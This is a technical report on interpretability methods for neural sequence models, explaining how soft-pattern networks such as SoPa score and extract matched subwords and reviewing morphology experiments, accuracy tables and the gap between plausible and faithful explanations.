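# Extracting matched subword patterns from neural sequence models: methods, ranking, validation and misreadings

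## What a matched subword is and what it can tell us

A neural network that processes words or sentences stores what it has learned as thousands or billions of numbers, which people can't interpret directly. Extracting matched subword patterns is one way to describe such a network in terms a person can check. Researchers run the network over many words, record which short strings of letters its learned detectors respond to most strongly, and count them. For a network that analyses English verbs, the list might contain `s$`, `ed$` and `ng`, where `$` marks the end of a word (`^` marks the beginning). These strings resemble the verb endings listed in a grammar book. How much the list reveals about the network depends on what counts as a match and what the reader infers from it.

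### From characters to output

A neural sequence model computes an output from a sequence of symbols. The symbols may be single characters or tokens. A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Because the network computes only with numbers, its first layer, the embedding, replaces each symbol with a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. An encoder then combines these vectors into a representation of the input.

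One common encoder is the LSTM, or long short-term memory network, which processes the symbols in order and updates a running state after each one. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, trained an LSTM on seven million characters of English Wikipedia to predict the next character. Three lines describe the whole computation:

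- xₜ = the row of the embedding table E for the character at position t
- hₜ = LSTM(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)
- probabilities of the next character = softmax(W hₜ + b)

Training sets the numbers in E, W, b and the LSTM itself. The softmax function turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to one. The state hₜ consists of 256 numbers, called hidden units, and a researcher can track any one of them as the model processes the text. Transformers, the design behind today's large language models, do not keep a running state. They process all positions at once, and each position takes in a weighted mixture of information from the others, which is called attention.

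The encoder is followed by a classifier if the output is one label from a fixed set, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, and by a decoder if the output is a sequence of unknown length, as in translation. The decoder generates one symbol at a time, each conditioned on the input and the symbols already generated, until it produces a special end symbol (Ács, 2025, *Morphology in the Age of Pre-trained Language Models*).

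In this report, a *pattern* is a learned detector inside the model that scores stretches of the input. The highest-scoring stretch in a word is the pattern's *match* in that word, and its score is the *match score*. Some models, such as soft-pattern networks, have such detectors built into the encoder. In other models, researchers have to find something that can serve as one.

### Subwords, tokens and morphemes

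The Hungarian word *ablakban* ("in a window") has two morphemes, *ablak* ("window") and the suffix *-ban* ("in"). A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning or grammatical function. The suffix also has the form *-ben*, because its vowel has to agree with the vowels of the stem. A useful pattern might therefore respond to both `ban` and `ben`. For this reason, *The Role of Interpretable Patterns in Deep Learning for Morphology* (Ács and Kornai, 2020) uses "pattern" for the abstract detector and "subword" for the string it matches.

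A subword here is any run of adjacent characters inside a word. The eight letters of *ablakban* contain 36 such runs, most of which don't follow morpheme boundaries. For instance, `kba` joins the last letter of the stem `ablak` to the first two letters of the suffix `ban`. Patterns match these strings too. In a worked example from Ács and Kornai, the four highest-scoring subwords of *ablakban* in one model are `ban`, `kba`, `lak` and `kban`, of which only `ban` is a morpheme.

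Much of the literature uses "subword" for what this report calls a token, which invites confusion. Tokens come from a procedure that runs before the language model's own training starts. In the common method of byte pair encoding, as Xu and Kim (2026), in *Tokenization and Morphological Fidelity in Uralic NLP*, explain, the procedure repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequency decides where the cuts fall. The word *házakban*, "in houses", has the same suffix as *ablakban*, and two Hungarian tokenizers split it differently:

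| Unit | *házakban* |
|---|---|
| Morphemes | ház + ak + ban (house, plural, in) |
| Tokens, PULI-GPT-3SX | ház + akban |
| Tokens, picur | ház + ak + ban |
| Subwords | all 36 runs of letters, among them `zak`, `kba` and `ban` |

Lajos Bencz built the tokenizer picur (2026) to cut at morpheme boundaries, and general-purpose tokenizers follow those boundaries less closely. *Exploring BERT's Vocabulary* (2019), a blog post, shows that the tokenizer of multilingual BERT, which covers 104 languages, cuts *Elvégezhetitek* ("you can carry it out") into El, vé, ge, zhet, ite and k, while the morphemes are El, végez, het and itek. Bencz also measured, over about a million pairs of Hungarian dictionary forms and inflected forms, how often the dictionary form is a single token and the inflected form begins with that token. The share was 44.1% for picur, 24.5% for PULI-GPT-3SX and 2.0% for Qwen3-8B.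 Bencz designed picur to keep stems whole in this way, so picur's lead is expected, and the gap between PULI-GPT-3SX and Qwen3-8B is more informative.

Researchers disagree about how well byte pair encoding fits Hungarian. Xu and Kim judge it often ill-suited to the Uralic languages, based mainly on part-of-speech tagging scores. Osváth, Molnár and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Tokenization Algorithms on Hungarian Language Model Performance*, found that its units aligned best with morphology among the methods they compared, although the choice of method made mostly small and statistically insignificant differences to model performance. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement, since Xu and Kim had only 910 Hungarian training sentences and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens.

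When a token coincides exactly with an ending, *The Limits of BPE Tokenization in Polish* (2026) treats this as a local convergence, which does not show that the tokenizer represents grammar. The same caution applies to a matched subword that happens to be a suffix.

### Three tasks on word forms

Small models of single words make a convenient test bed, because a grammar already states which part of the word should matter. Ács and Kornai took their words from UniMorph, a collection of inflection tables drawn from Wiktionary. Each entry gives a dictionary form (the lemma), an inflected form and a set of grammatical tags, for example *ablak*, *ablakban*, and N IN+ESS SG, which stands for a singular noun in the "in" case. They trained separate models for three tasks, with 10,000 training examples per language. The input is always the inflected form:

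| Input | Morphological analysis | Lemmatization | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ablakban* (Hungarian) | N IN+ESS SG | *ablak* | *ablakban* |
| *hugging* (English) | V V.PTCP PRS | *hug* | *hugging* |
| *désinstalleriez* (French) | V COND 2 PL | *désinstaller* | *désinstalleriez* |

In morphological analysis, the model outputs the tags, which in these languages depend largely on the ending. In lemmatization, it outputs the dictionary form, so it has to drop the ending and reproduce the stem, sometimes with a change of spelling, as when *hugging* loses a g. In copying, it outputs the input unchanged. Ács and Kornai include copying, which requires no grammar, as a control. If a subword also ranks high in copying, its rank in analysis may have nothing to do with grammar.

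### Four claims about one suffix

Suppose that `ed$` appears near the top of a list that someone has extracted from a model of English verbs. A reader could take this to support any of four claims, in increasing order of strength:

1. Occurrence: `ed$` is common in the data.
2. Match: a pattern in the model matches `ed$`.
3. Effect: the match changes the model's output.
4. Rule: the model follows the rule that `ed$` suggests, namely that a verb ending in -ed is a past form.

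Occurrence does not entail a match. How often a subword occurs, its base rate, is a fact about the word list and holds before anyone trains a model. A regular English verb uses its -ed form both as past tense and as past participle, which makes two of the five forms that UniMorph records for it, so `ed$` is bound to be common. Yet Ács and Kornai gave their English models the same source words in all three tasks, and `ed$` is among the ten most frequently matched subwords for copying and for morphological analysis but not for lemmatization. The base rate stayed the same while the matches changed. (`ed$` may still turn up further down the lemmatization list.)

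A match also doesn't show that a pattern affects the model's output. A pattern that always reports its best-scoring subword has a match in every word, however useless, because some subword has to score highest. Later layers can give the score almost no weight, or several patterns can carry the same information, so that removing one changes nothing. Researchers have repeatedly run into this problem with probing, where they train a small classifier to recover some property from a network's internal vectors. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) reports that models encode linguistic properties even when their task does not require them. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) explains that a model can use a property only if it can be extracted from the model's representations, but that extracting it is not enough to show that the model uses it.

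Kementchedjhieva and Lopez found a hidden unit in their character model whose activation often peaks at the ends of words. They suggest that it signals the end of a familiar string, after which a suffix may well follow. A more obvious interpretation is that the unit helps the model predict a space, but over the whole training set, the correlation between its activation and the probability of a following space was only 0.08. This is evidence against the obvious interpretation, although a correlation can't show what would happen if someone switched the unit off.

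The hardest step is showing that a match with an effect reflects a rule. If hiding the last two letters of *walked* changes the tag from past to present, the match affects how the model labels that word. But a model that followed the rule of labelling every word ending in `ed` as past would also label *need*, *bleed* and *embed* as past forms. A model that labels them correctly must be combining `ed$` with other information about the word, or it has memorised the exceptions. Some errors suggest a rule but don't prove one. The model of Kementchedjhieva and Lopez produced the non-word *breaked* when they let it generate text, which looks like a rule applied where English blocks it. However, resemblance to *leaked* and *sneaked* would produce the same form without the model having a rule.

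Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these two explanations in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*. They studied how GPT-J, a language model with public training data, turns adjectives into nouns with -ity or -ness. They generated 50 made-up adjectives for each of four endings and compared GPT-J's choices with those of two simpler models fitted to the same training data, one that learns rules and one that relies on similarity to stored words. The regular endings did not distinguish the two explanations, because both simpler models agreed with GPT-J in 89.3% of cases for -able (as in *available*) and 99.7% for -ish (*selfish*). For the variable ending -ous, the best similarity model agreed with GPT-J in 70.3% of cases and the best rule model in 65.7%. For -ive, the figures were 68.8% and 66.2%, a difference that is not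 statistically significant.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that their findings refute a rule-based account, which is a stronger claim than these margins support. Their other result is better evidence. GPT-J's preferences varied with the frequency of individual words even among perfectly regular forms, which a similarity account predicts and a pure rule does not. Whether or not the findings refute a rule-based account, rule-like behaviour on regular material is not evidence of a rule, and this is the part of their argument that matters most for pattern lists.

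More recent studies also suggest that regular output does not show that a model has learned a rule. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026) argues that language models do not encode German definite articles strictly as rules, and that they rely on memorized associations for some nouns and contexts. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) compares models with 107 Spanish speakers who had completed the paradigms of 15 invented verbs. It reports that the models learned the pattern but did not generalize it as humans do.

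The four claims also need different kinds of evidence. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts findings about models by the conclusions they support. An observed association supports the conclusion that some information is present, while an intervention supports the conclusion that changing a given part changes the output under the tested conditions. The paper adds that the literature often reports associations in causal language. A frequency list reports an association, so it can support claims of occurrence and match, but a claim of effect needs an intervention. A claim about a rule needs further evidence, because several mechanisms can respond to one intervention in the same way. The natural test is a word for which those mechanisms would give different outputs, such as *embed* or an invented verb.

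### Plausible and faithful explanations

A list can look right and still misdescribe the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard terms. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its output. Either can occur without the other. `ed$` is a plausible explanation of a past-tense tag because school grammars teach that ending. `kba` is an implausible explanation of the tag for *ablakban*, but it could be faithful. The Hungarian verb *robban*, "explodes", ends in `ban` but doesn't contain the suffix *-ban*, and a model that relied on `kba` instead of `ban` would not mistake the end of *robban* for that suffix.

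To show that an explanation can look sensible without being faithful, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because someone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation.

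The most natural check on a pattern list, comparing it with a grammar, measures whether the patterns are linguistically plausible, not how much the model's output depends on them. Ács reports examining the extracted patterns by hand for this "linguistic plausibility". Ács and Kornai also describe their network as interpretable by design. This is partly justified, because the match scores enter the computation and a list of matches accurately records what matched. But the list doesn't show how much each match affects the output. Jacovi and Goldberg ask researchers to hold models of this sort to the same tests as any other.

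They also think it is a mistake to demand perfect faithfulness, because an explanation simpler than the model has to leave something out and so will always differ from the model on some input. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which tasks or inputs. This is still difficult to measure. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers have to use indirect measures based on different assumptions, and the results can vary between tasks and models.

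How faithful a pattern list must be depends on who uses it. For linguists who want to know whether a network discovers suffixes without being told about them, a plausible list is a reasonable source of hypotheses to test. A developer debugging a model needs the listed patterns to actually affect the output, because removing a suspicious pattern fixes nothing if the output never depended on it. Auditors have the most to lose from an unfaithful list. Ács considers interpretability crucial wherever an application requires accountability, and Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. In such a case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none.

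## How a soft-pattern network finds its best match

The detectors in Ács and Kornai's word models come from SoPa, a text classifier that Schwartz, Thomson and Smith (2018) built from "soft patterns", which are small weighted finite-state automata. SoPa reads words and Ács and Kornai's version reads letters, but both find matches by the same calculation, which is short enough to do by hand.

### From hard patterns to soft ones

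A finite-state automaton is a set of states joined by transitions, each labeled with the symbols that allow a move along it. The automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts the string if some path uses up all the symbols and ends in a final state. In a weighted automaton, each transition also has a number, and a path's score is the product of the numbers along it. A weighted automaton therefore returns a score for the string instead of only yes or no.

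In the lecture slides *Rational Recurrences for Empirical Natural Language Processing*, Smith develops the idea from phrases in film reviews. One pattern requires an adjective from a fixed list, then *portrait*, then *of*, then an article. Smith gives *mesmerizing* a weight of 2.0, *portrait* and *of* 1.0 each, and the article 1.1, so *mesmerizing portrait of an* scores 2.0 × 1.0 × 1.0 × 1.1 = 2.2. But *clear-eyed picture of the* scores 0, because the pattern doesn't list *picture*. SoPa avoids this brittleness by calculating each weight from the word's vector, so words with similar vectors get similar weights whether or not anyone listed them.

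A soft pattern has a START state, an END state and usually some states in between. Three kinds of transition are possible from a state i when the next symbol is x:

- Main transition: uses up x and moves to state i+1, with score E(wᵢ · vₓ + bᵢ)
- Self-loop: uses up x and stays in state i, with score E(uᵢ · vₓ + aᵢ)
- Epsilon transition: moves to state i+1 without using up a symbol, with score E(cᵢ)

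Here vₓ is the vector of x, and training determines the vectors wᵢ and uᵢ and the numbers aᵢ, bᵢ and cᵢ. The encoder E is usually the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Every other transition scores 0. A self-loop lets a pattern match an extra symbol, and an epsilon transition lets it match one fewer. A pattern with d states has d−1 main transitions, so it tends to match d−1 symbols.

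The learned values of w and b determine how selective a transition is. Suppose that all word vectors have length one, as in Schwartz and colleagues' experiments, that w is ten times the vector of *portrait*, and that b is −5. *Portrait* then scores σ(5) = 0.99. A word whose vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to that of *portrait* scores σ(3) = 0.95, and an unrelated word with a similarity of zero scores σ(−5) = 0.007. If w is a hundred times the vector of *portrait* and b is −95, *portrait* still scores 0.99, but the similar word scores less than 0.000001. If w is zero and b is large, every word scores close to 1, and the transition acts as a wildcard.

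### Scoring every span in one pass

With its boundary markers, `^walked$` has eight symbols and therefore 36 spans, and self-loops allow more than one path through the longer ones. SoPa doesn't have to score them one by one. After each symbol it updates one number per state, hₜ[i], which is the score of the best path that ends in state i after symbol t. Without epsilon transitions, the calculation is:

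- hₜ[START] = 1 at every step
- hₜ[i] = the larger of hₜ₋₁[i−1] × main(xₜ) and hₜ₋₁[i] × loop(xₜ)
- match score = the largest hₜ[END] over all t

In the second line, the main transition leads from state i−1 to state i, and the self-loop stays at state i. A match can begin at any symbol because START is always 1, and it can end at any symbol because the last line covers every t. The result is the best score of any span. A program that also stores which option scored best at each step can trace the best path back and recover the span. If epsilon transitions are on, each step ends by also comparing hₜ[i] with the product of hₜ[i−1] and the epsilon score. Schwartz and colleagues allow at most one epsilon transition between two symbols.

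This is the Viterbi algorithm. Peng, Schwartz and colleagues (2018) explain in *Rational Recurrences* that other pairs of operations can replace "max" and "times" as long as they obey certain laws of arithmetic, which make the system a semiring. With addition in place of "max", SoPa would calculate roughly how often a pattern occurs in a document. Schwartz and colleagues chose the maximum because they expected a pattern to occur at most once in a short text. The maximum also makes extraction straightforward because it comes from one particular span, whereas a sum mixes contributions from all of them.

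For a worked example with invented values, take a pattern with three states. Its first main transition scores 0.9 for `e` and 0.1 for anything else. Its second scores 0.8 for `d` and 0.1 for anything else. The self-loop on the middle state scores 0.2 for every symbol, and epsilon is off. (Self-loops on START and END could not raise the maximum here, so the example leaves them out.) For `^walked$`, the numbers develop as follows:

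| Symbol read | Middle state | END |
|---|---|---|
| ^ | 0.1 | 0 |
| w | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| a | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| l | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| k | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| e | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| d | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| $ | 0.1 | 0.018 |

At `e`, the middle state's score rises to 0.9. At `d`, the second main transition leads to END with a score of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This is the highest value in the END column, so the match is `ed`. The 0.18 in the `d` row is 0.9 × 0.2, the score for treating `d` as an extra letter and staying in the middle state for a later letter.

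In `^bends$`, the highest-scoring path uses the self-loop. The span `en` scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but `end` scores 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.144. The self-loop matches the `n`, so a pattern with two main transitions matches three letters. Since every sigmoid score is below 1, each extra letter lowers the total, which keeps matches close to their intended length.

### A match even where nothing fits

The word `^bakes$` contains no `d`, so the pattern's best match is `es`, which scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In `^sing$`, where neither letter occurs, all five pairs of neighbouring symbols tie at 0.01, but one of them is still chosen because taking the maximum always yields a match. If only the matched strings are recorded, `ed` at 0.72 and `es` at 0.09 count equally. `es` then looks like a sensible find because English has an ending spelled that way, even though the pattern gives `s` the lowest score it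 gives any letter in that position.

SoPa passes only the score of each pattern's best match to the rest of the classifier, not the matched string. With k patterns, a text becomes a list of k scores, which a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron, converts into probabilities for the possible labels. The score is 0.72 for *walked* and 0.09 for *bakes*, where the match is `es`. For `^bad$`, the match is `ad`, which scores 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08. So `es` and `ad` give the perceptron almost the same input, although they have no letter in common.

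Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, studied the effect of this in convolutional networks that also keep only the highest score from each detector, called a filter. They call a matched phrase *deliberate* if it was kept because it scored high, and *accidental* if it was kept only because nothing else in the text scored higher. To separate the two, they identified the class each filter's score counts towards, then set the filter's threshold at the lowest value above which at least 75% of its scores came from texts that the network assigned to that class.

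When Jacovi and colleagues set every filter score below its threshold to zero in a model of film reviews, about 44% of the scores disappeared and accuracy rose slightly. One filter lost 99.99% of its scores without harm to the model. A low score is still informative, because a zero shows that nothing fitted. But the particular phrase behind a low score made no useful difference, and a list of matches would still include it. In one favourable product review, a filter that counts towards the negative class returned *fits perfectly* and the full stop after it. Jacovi and colleagues write that many negative filters were "forced" to choose a phrase in this review, and that these phrases did not pass their thresholds.

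### The convolutional network inside SoPa

These results bear on SoPa because a one-layer convolutional network is a restricted SoPa. Such a network moves a window of fixed width along the text. At each position, a filter calculates a weighted sum of the numbers in the window's word vectors, and max-pooling keeps the filter's highest value. Schwartz and colleagues get from a soft pattern to a filter in three steps:

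1. Remove the self-loops and epsilon transitions. A pattern with d+1 states now matches exactly d symbols.
2. Replace the sigmoid with the identity function, which leaves its input unchanged. A main transition now scores wⱼ · vₓ + bⱼ, with no upper limit.
3. Add the scores along a path instead of multiplying them. This is max-sum scoring, as opposed to max-product.

The score of the span starting at position i is then the sum of wⱼ · v(xᵢ₊ⱼ) + bⱼ for j from 0 to d−1. Joining the d weight vectors end to end gives one long vector W, and joining the word vectors in the window gives another, Vᵢ. The score becomes W · Vᵢ + B, where B is the sum of the bⱼ. A convolutional filter of width d computes the same score. Taking the maximum over all positions is max-pooling, and k patterns correspond to k filters. The equivalence holds only for linear filters. A convolutional network can also use a more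 complicated function of the window, which SoPa can't reproduce because its operations must obey the semiring laws.

Of these changes, dropping the sigmoid alters the meaning of a match more than replacing products with sums, since taking logarithms turns a product into a sum anyway. With the sigmoid, no symbol can score above 1, so a perfect `e` can't make up for a wrong letter after it. A convolutional filter has no such limit, so one very high score can make up for low ones. The top phrase for one filter that Jacovi and colleagues trained on electronics reviews is *still working perfect*, which scores 6.42, and *perfect* alone contributes 3.62 of that.

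Fixed windows also limit what a network can recognise in principle. Merrill (2021), in *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP*, gives the example of strings that contain exactly one b among any number of a's. An ordinary finite-state automaton can check this easily, but a max-pooled convolutional network can't. For example, *aaabaaa* and *aaabaaabaaa* contain the same three-letter windows (*aaa*, *aab*, *aba* and *baa*), so every filter of that width has the same maximum in both, and the network has to give them the same label. The same problem arises for wider windows with longer strings. A soft pattern with two main transitions for b and a self-loop that absorbs the a's between them could detect the second b, provided that the self-loop's score stays close to 1.

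Peng and colleagues showed that each hidden unit in several recurrent networks, including the simple recurrent unit and the quasi-recurrent network, also calculates the score of a weighted automaton. This doesn't always make the unit readable. For a quasi-recurrent network with windows of K words, the number of states needed grows exponentially with K, and Peng and colleagues regard this result as more conceptual than practical.

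### Accuracy on three classification tasks

Schwartz and colleagues tested SoPa on three tasks with two labels each. SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative, with 6,920 for training and 1,821 for testing. The Amazon task applies the same labels to electronics reviews, with 20,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. ROC comes from a story-understanding test in which the model must choose the coherent ending of a short story. Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, had found that a simple classifier could tell right endings from wrong ones by their style, without the story. The SoPa experiment uses only the endings, so the ROC figures measure how well SoPa detects style.

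The comparison included four other models. One is a classifier based on hard patterns of words and wildcards, and another is a deep averaging network, which averages the word vectors. The remaining two are a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the text in both directions, and a one-layer convolutional network. The lower rows of the table give the ablations, in which Schwartz and colleagues removed parts of SoPa:

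| Model | ROC (%) | SST (%) | Amazon (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard patterns | 62.2 | 75.5 | 88.5 |
| Deep averaging network | 64.3 | 83.1 | 85.4 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 65.2 | 84.8 | 90.8 |
| Convolutional network | 64.3 | 82.2 | 90.2 |
| SoPa | 66.5 | 85.6 | 90.5 |
| SoPa, max-sum and identity encoder | 64.4 | 84.8 | 90.0 |
| – also without self-loops | 63.2 | 84.6 | 89.8 |
| – also without epsilon transitions | 64.3 | 83.6 | 89.7 |
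| – also without either | 64.0 | 85.0 | 89.5 |

SoPa has the highest accuracy on ROC and SST and comes within 0.3 points of the LSTM on Amazon. It has about 255,000 parameters, compared with 844,000 to 1.5 million for the LSTM. Its 0.8-point lead on SST amounts to about 15 test sentences, which could be due to sampling error. Schwartz and colleagues also trained the models on random subsets of the SST and Amazon data, and SoPa did substantially better than all the others with 100 training examples. This is stronger evidence that the restricted design helps, at least when data is scarce.

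The ablations give little evidence that flexible matching makes SoPa accurate. Removing both self-loops and epsilon transitions from the max-sum version raised its accuracy on SST from 84.8% to 85.0% and lowered it by half a point or less on the other two tasks. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the scoring method and the encoder matter most, and that these transitions have little effect. They did not remove the transitions from the full max-product version, where the effect might differ. The max-sum version without them, shown in the last row, is equivalent to a convolutional network with several window widths. On SST, it scores 2.8 points higher than the convolutional network in the upper half of the table. Most of SoPa's advantage over that network on SST must therefore come from something other than soft matching, perhaps the mixture of pattern lengths.

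SoPa is now of historical interest as a classifier. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports accuracies between 93.8% and 94.7% for fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa on the validation set of SST-2, a version of the same sentiment task. Later work on SoPa has focused more on its readability, as in Ács and Kornai's study of word forms and the master's thesis *SoPa++*, which adapts the model for explainability.

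### Reading a pattern from its top phrases

To find out what a pattern has learned, Schwartz and colleagues calculate its score for every phrase in the training data and display the five phrases with the highest scores. They show six patterns from their best SST model, among them these three:

| Five highest-scoring phrases | Common theme |
|---|---|
| mesmerizing portrait of a; engrossing portrait of a; clear-eyed portrait of an; fascinating portrait of a; self-assured portrait of small | praise |
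| is deadly dull; a numbingly dull; is remarkably dull; is a phlegmatic; an utterly incompetent | criticism |
| five minutes; four minutes; final minutes; first half-hour; fifteen minutes | time |

The phrases show why the patterns are called "soft". In the last row, *half-hour* takes the place of *minutes*, which a hard pattern would allow only if someone had listed both words. In another of the six patterns, all five phrases skip the same step by an epsilon transition, so training had in effect shortened that pattern by one word. Schwartz and colleagues had not planned this use of epsilon transitions.

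The "minutes" pattern is as coherent as the others, but it concerns time, and the model's task is to judge sentiment. Perhaps reviewers mention minutes more often when a film bores them and the classifier uses this, or perhaps the next layer gives the pattern's score almost no weight. The five phrases would be the same in both cases, because they depend only on the pattern and the training text. Setting the pattern's score to zero would help distinguish these cases. Schwartz and colleagues do this with one pattern at a time to explain individual classifications.

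Five phrases may also be too few to show everything a pattern responds to. Jacovi and colleagues grouped all the phrases that passed a filter's threshold by which of their words scored high. One filter, from a model of business reviews, responded to two unrelated families of phrases. In 83% of its phrases, the score came mainly from an intensifier and a positive word, as in *am so grateful*. The other 17% began with words like *go wrong*, which in these reviews nearly always follow *can't* or *won't*. The highest-scoring phrases for such a filter can all come from one family, so a short list may miss the other.

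Low scores can also be informative, because the next layer can treat them as evidence for the opposite label. Dodge, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *RNN Architecture Learning with Sparse Regularization*, therefore display the lowest-scoring phrases next to the highest. They trained similar automata on Amazon reviews with a penalty that removes unneeded states, and obtained a model with 88% accuracy and only three patterns, few enough to display in full. One pattern has *not worth the time* at the top and phrases with *extremely pleased* at the bottom. Another contrasts *miserable* with *superb*. The third is less coherent, with phrases that combine words such as *bad*, *horrible* and *best* with *ltd*, *buyer* or a printer's model number. Dodge and colleagues suggest that this pattern just collects single words that express sentiment. The display has to show the complete match, so it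 also includes the other words in the phrase.

All these displays assume that a phrase's score depends only on the words in it. This is true in SoPa because each word has one fixed vector. Dodge and colleagues also trained a four-pattern model on vectors from BERT, where each word's vector depends on the whole sentence. On reviews of kitchen products, this model reached 92.0% accuracy, against 90.8% for the best baseline, but its patterns were harder to interpret. Many of the top phrases contain the marker that BERT places at the start of a text. The marker has no meaning of its own, but its vector can reflect the sentiment of the entire sentence, so the score of a pattern that matches it may depend on words outside the displayed phrase.

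## Listing the most frequently matched subwords

Schwartz and colleagues built SoPa for classification. Ács and Kornai needed a model that could output a sequence, such as a lemma or a series of tags, so they used SoPa's patterns as the encoder and added an LSTM decoder. They trained this model, SoPa Seq2seq, to analyse, lemmatize and copy inflected words, then listed the strings its patterns matched most often.

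### Data and models

Ács and Kornai downloaded UniMorph data for 109 languages. For each of the 29 languages with enough data, they drew 10,000 words for training, 2,000 for development (deciding when to stop training) and 2,000 for testing. The Hungarian sample contains nouns and verbs. The English and French samples contain only verbs, so an `s$` in an English list comes from forms like *walks*, never from plurals like *dogs*.

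The encoder has 120 patterns, 40 each with three, four and five states. Since START and END count as states, these patterns normally match two, three and four symbols. Schwartz and colleagues used 30 to 70 patterns for their classifiers and saw no benefit from more than a few dozen. They also used pretrained word vectors, which they kept fixed during training. In SoPa Seq2seq, each letter starts with a random vector of 50 numbers that is adjusted during training, so any similarity between, say, `a` and `e` has to be learned.

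The decoder receives information from the encoder by two routes:

- The 120 final match scores set its initial state.
- At every output step, attention gives it a weighted sum of the encoder's intermediate outputs, which SoPa produces as it reads the word.

The baseline has the same kind of decoder with attention, but its encoder is a bidirectional LSTM. All LSTMs have one layer and 64 hidden units. Ács and Kornai found SoPa harder to train, so they halved its learning rate whenever the loss on the development words had not fallen for four passes through the training data.

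### Accuracy and the choice of languages

An output counts as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. Ács and Kornai's conference slides give the accuracies for four languages, in per cent:

| Language | Analysis: LSTM / SoPa | Lemmatization: LSTM / SoPa | Copying: LSTM / SoPa |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77.2 / 77.8 | 90.6 / 74.2 | 99.0 / 89.9 |
| French | 69.6 / 70.9 | 85.2 / 67.1 | 99.7 / 87.1 |
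| Hungarian | 93.2 / 90.0 | 92.5 / 55.9 | 99.4 / 67.9 |
| Finnish | 78.4 / 75.1 | 75.6 / 35.4 | 98.7 / 65.3 |

SoPa performs about as well as the baseline in analysis but far worse in copying and lemmatization. Ács and Kornai argue that soft patterns suit analysis because a tag often corresponds to a single morpheme with a few possible spellings. Copying and lemmatization require the decoder to rebuild most of the word from a summary.

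The paper describes SoPa as "often surpassing" the baseline in analysis, whereas Ács said in a 2024 talk that the baseline is always better. The figures above don't strongly support either claim. SoPa leads by 12 words out of 2,000 in English and 26 in French, which could be chance. English is also a poor test, because its verbs have five sets of tags but on average only four distinct forms. For example, *hugged* on its own could be past tense or past participle, so accuracy can't go much above 80%, and both models are close to that. In a separate test on Hungarian, with words from a text corpus and a more detailed set of tags, Ács found SoPa noticeably less accurate than two LSTM models with attention.

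Ács and Kornai kept only the languages in which SoPa reached at least 40% accuracy on the development words in all three tasks, since they saw no reason to trust the representations of a bad model. This left Adyghe, Armenian, Bulgarian, Catalan, Danish, English, French, Georgian, Hungarian, Kurdish, Quechua and Turkish. The rule makes sense for comparing tasks, but it also discards good models, such as the Finnish analysis model, which at 75.1% is more accurate than the French one.

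### From matches to a list

The extraction itself is simple:

1. Run a trained model on a set of inflected forms.
2. In each word, find the highest-scoring subword for each pattern.
3. Count how often each string occurs among these matches.
4. List the ten strings with the highest counts.

Neither the paper nor the dissertation specifies whether step 3 uses all 120 patterns or only the ten that score highest in each word, as the similarity measure described below does. They also don't specify which words are counted, whether those include words the model got wrong, or whether a string counts more than once when several patterns match it in the same word. Neither gives the counts, so the first string on the list could be ten times as frequent as the tenth or barely more frequent.

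The choice in step 3 could change the lists considerably. If all patterns count, every word adds 120 matches, including those from patterns that fit nothing in the word. If only the ten best count, most of these spurious matches disappear, but short patterns gain an advantage because a match score is a product of numbers below 1. With 0.9 for every transition, a two-symbol match scores 0.81 and a four-symbol match 0.66.

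Ács and Kornai print the lists for three languages:

| Task | Language | Ten most frequently matched subwords |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | English | `d$`, `s$`, `e$`, `es$`, `$`, `ed`, `ed$`, `o`, `ng`, `g$` |
| Analysis | French | `s$`, `t$`, `z$`, `nt$`, `ez$`, `e$`, `ai`, `er`, `ns$`, `es$` |
| Analysis | Hungarian | `l$`, `t$`, `n$`, `k$`, `ek`, `a$`, `$`, `g$`, `á$`, `ak$` |
| Copying | English | `ed`, `e$`, `ed$`, `es`, `in`, `at`, `re`, `s$`, `te`, `ri` |
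| Copying | French | `s$`, `ss`, `is`, `as`, `ie`, `ai`, `z$`, `nt`, `ns`, `en` |
| Copying | Hungarian | `l$`, `n$`, `k$`, `sz`, `t$`, `nk$`, `kk`, `el`, `ok`, `na` |
| Lemmatization | English | `at`, `g$`, `er`, `in`, `ng`, `iz`, `s$`, `en`, `ize`, `es` |
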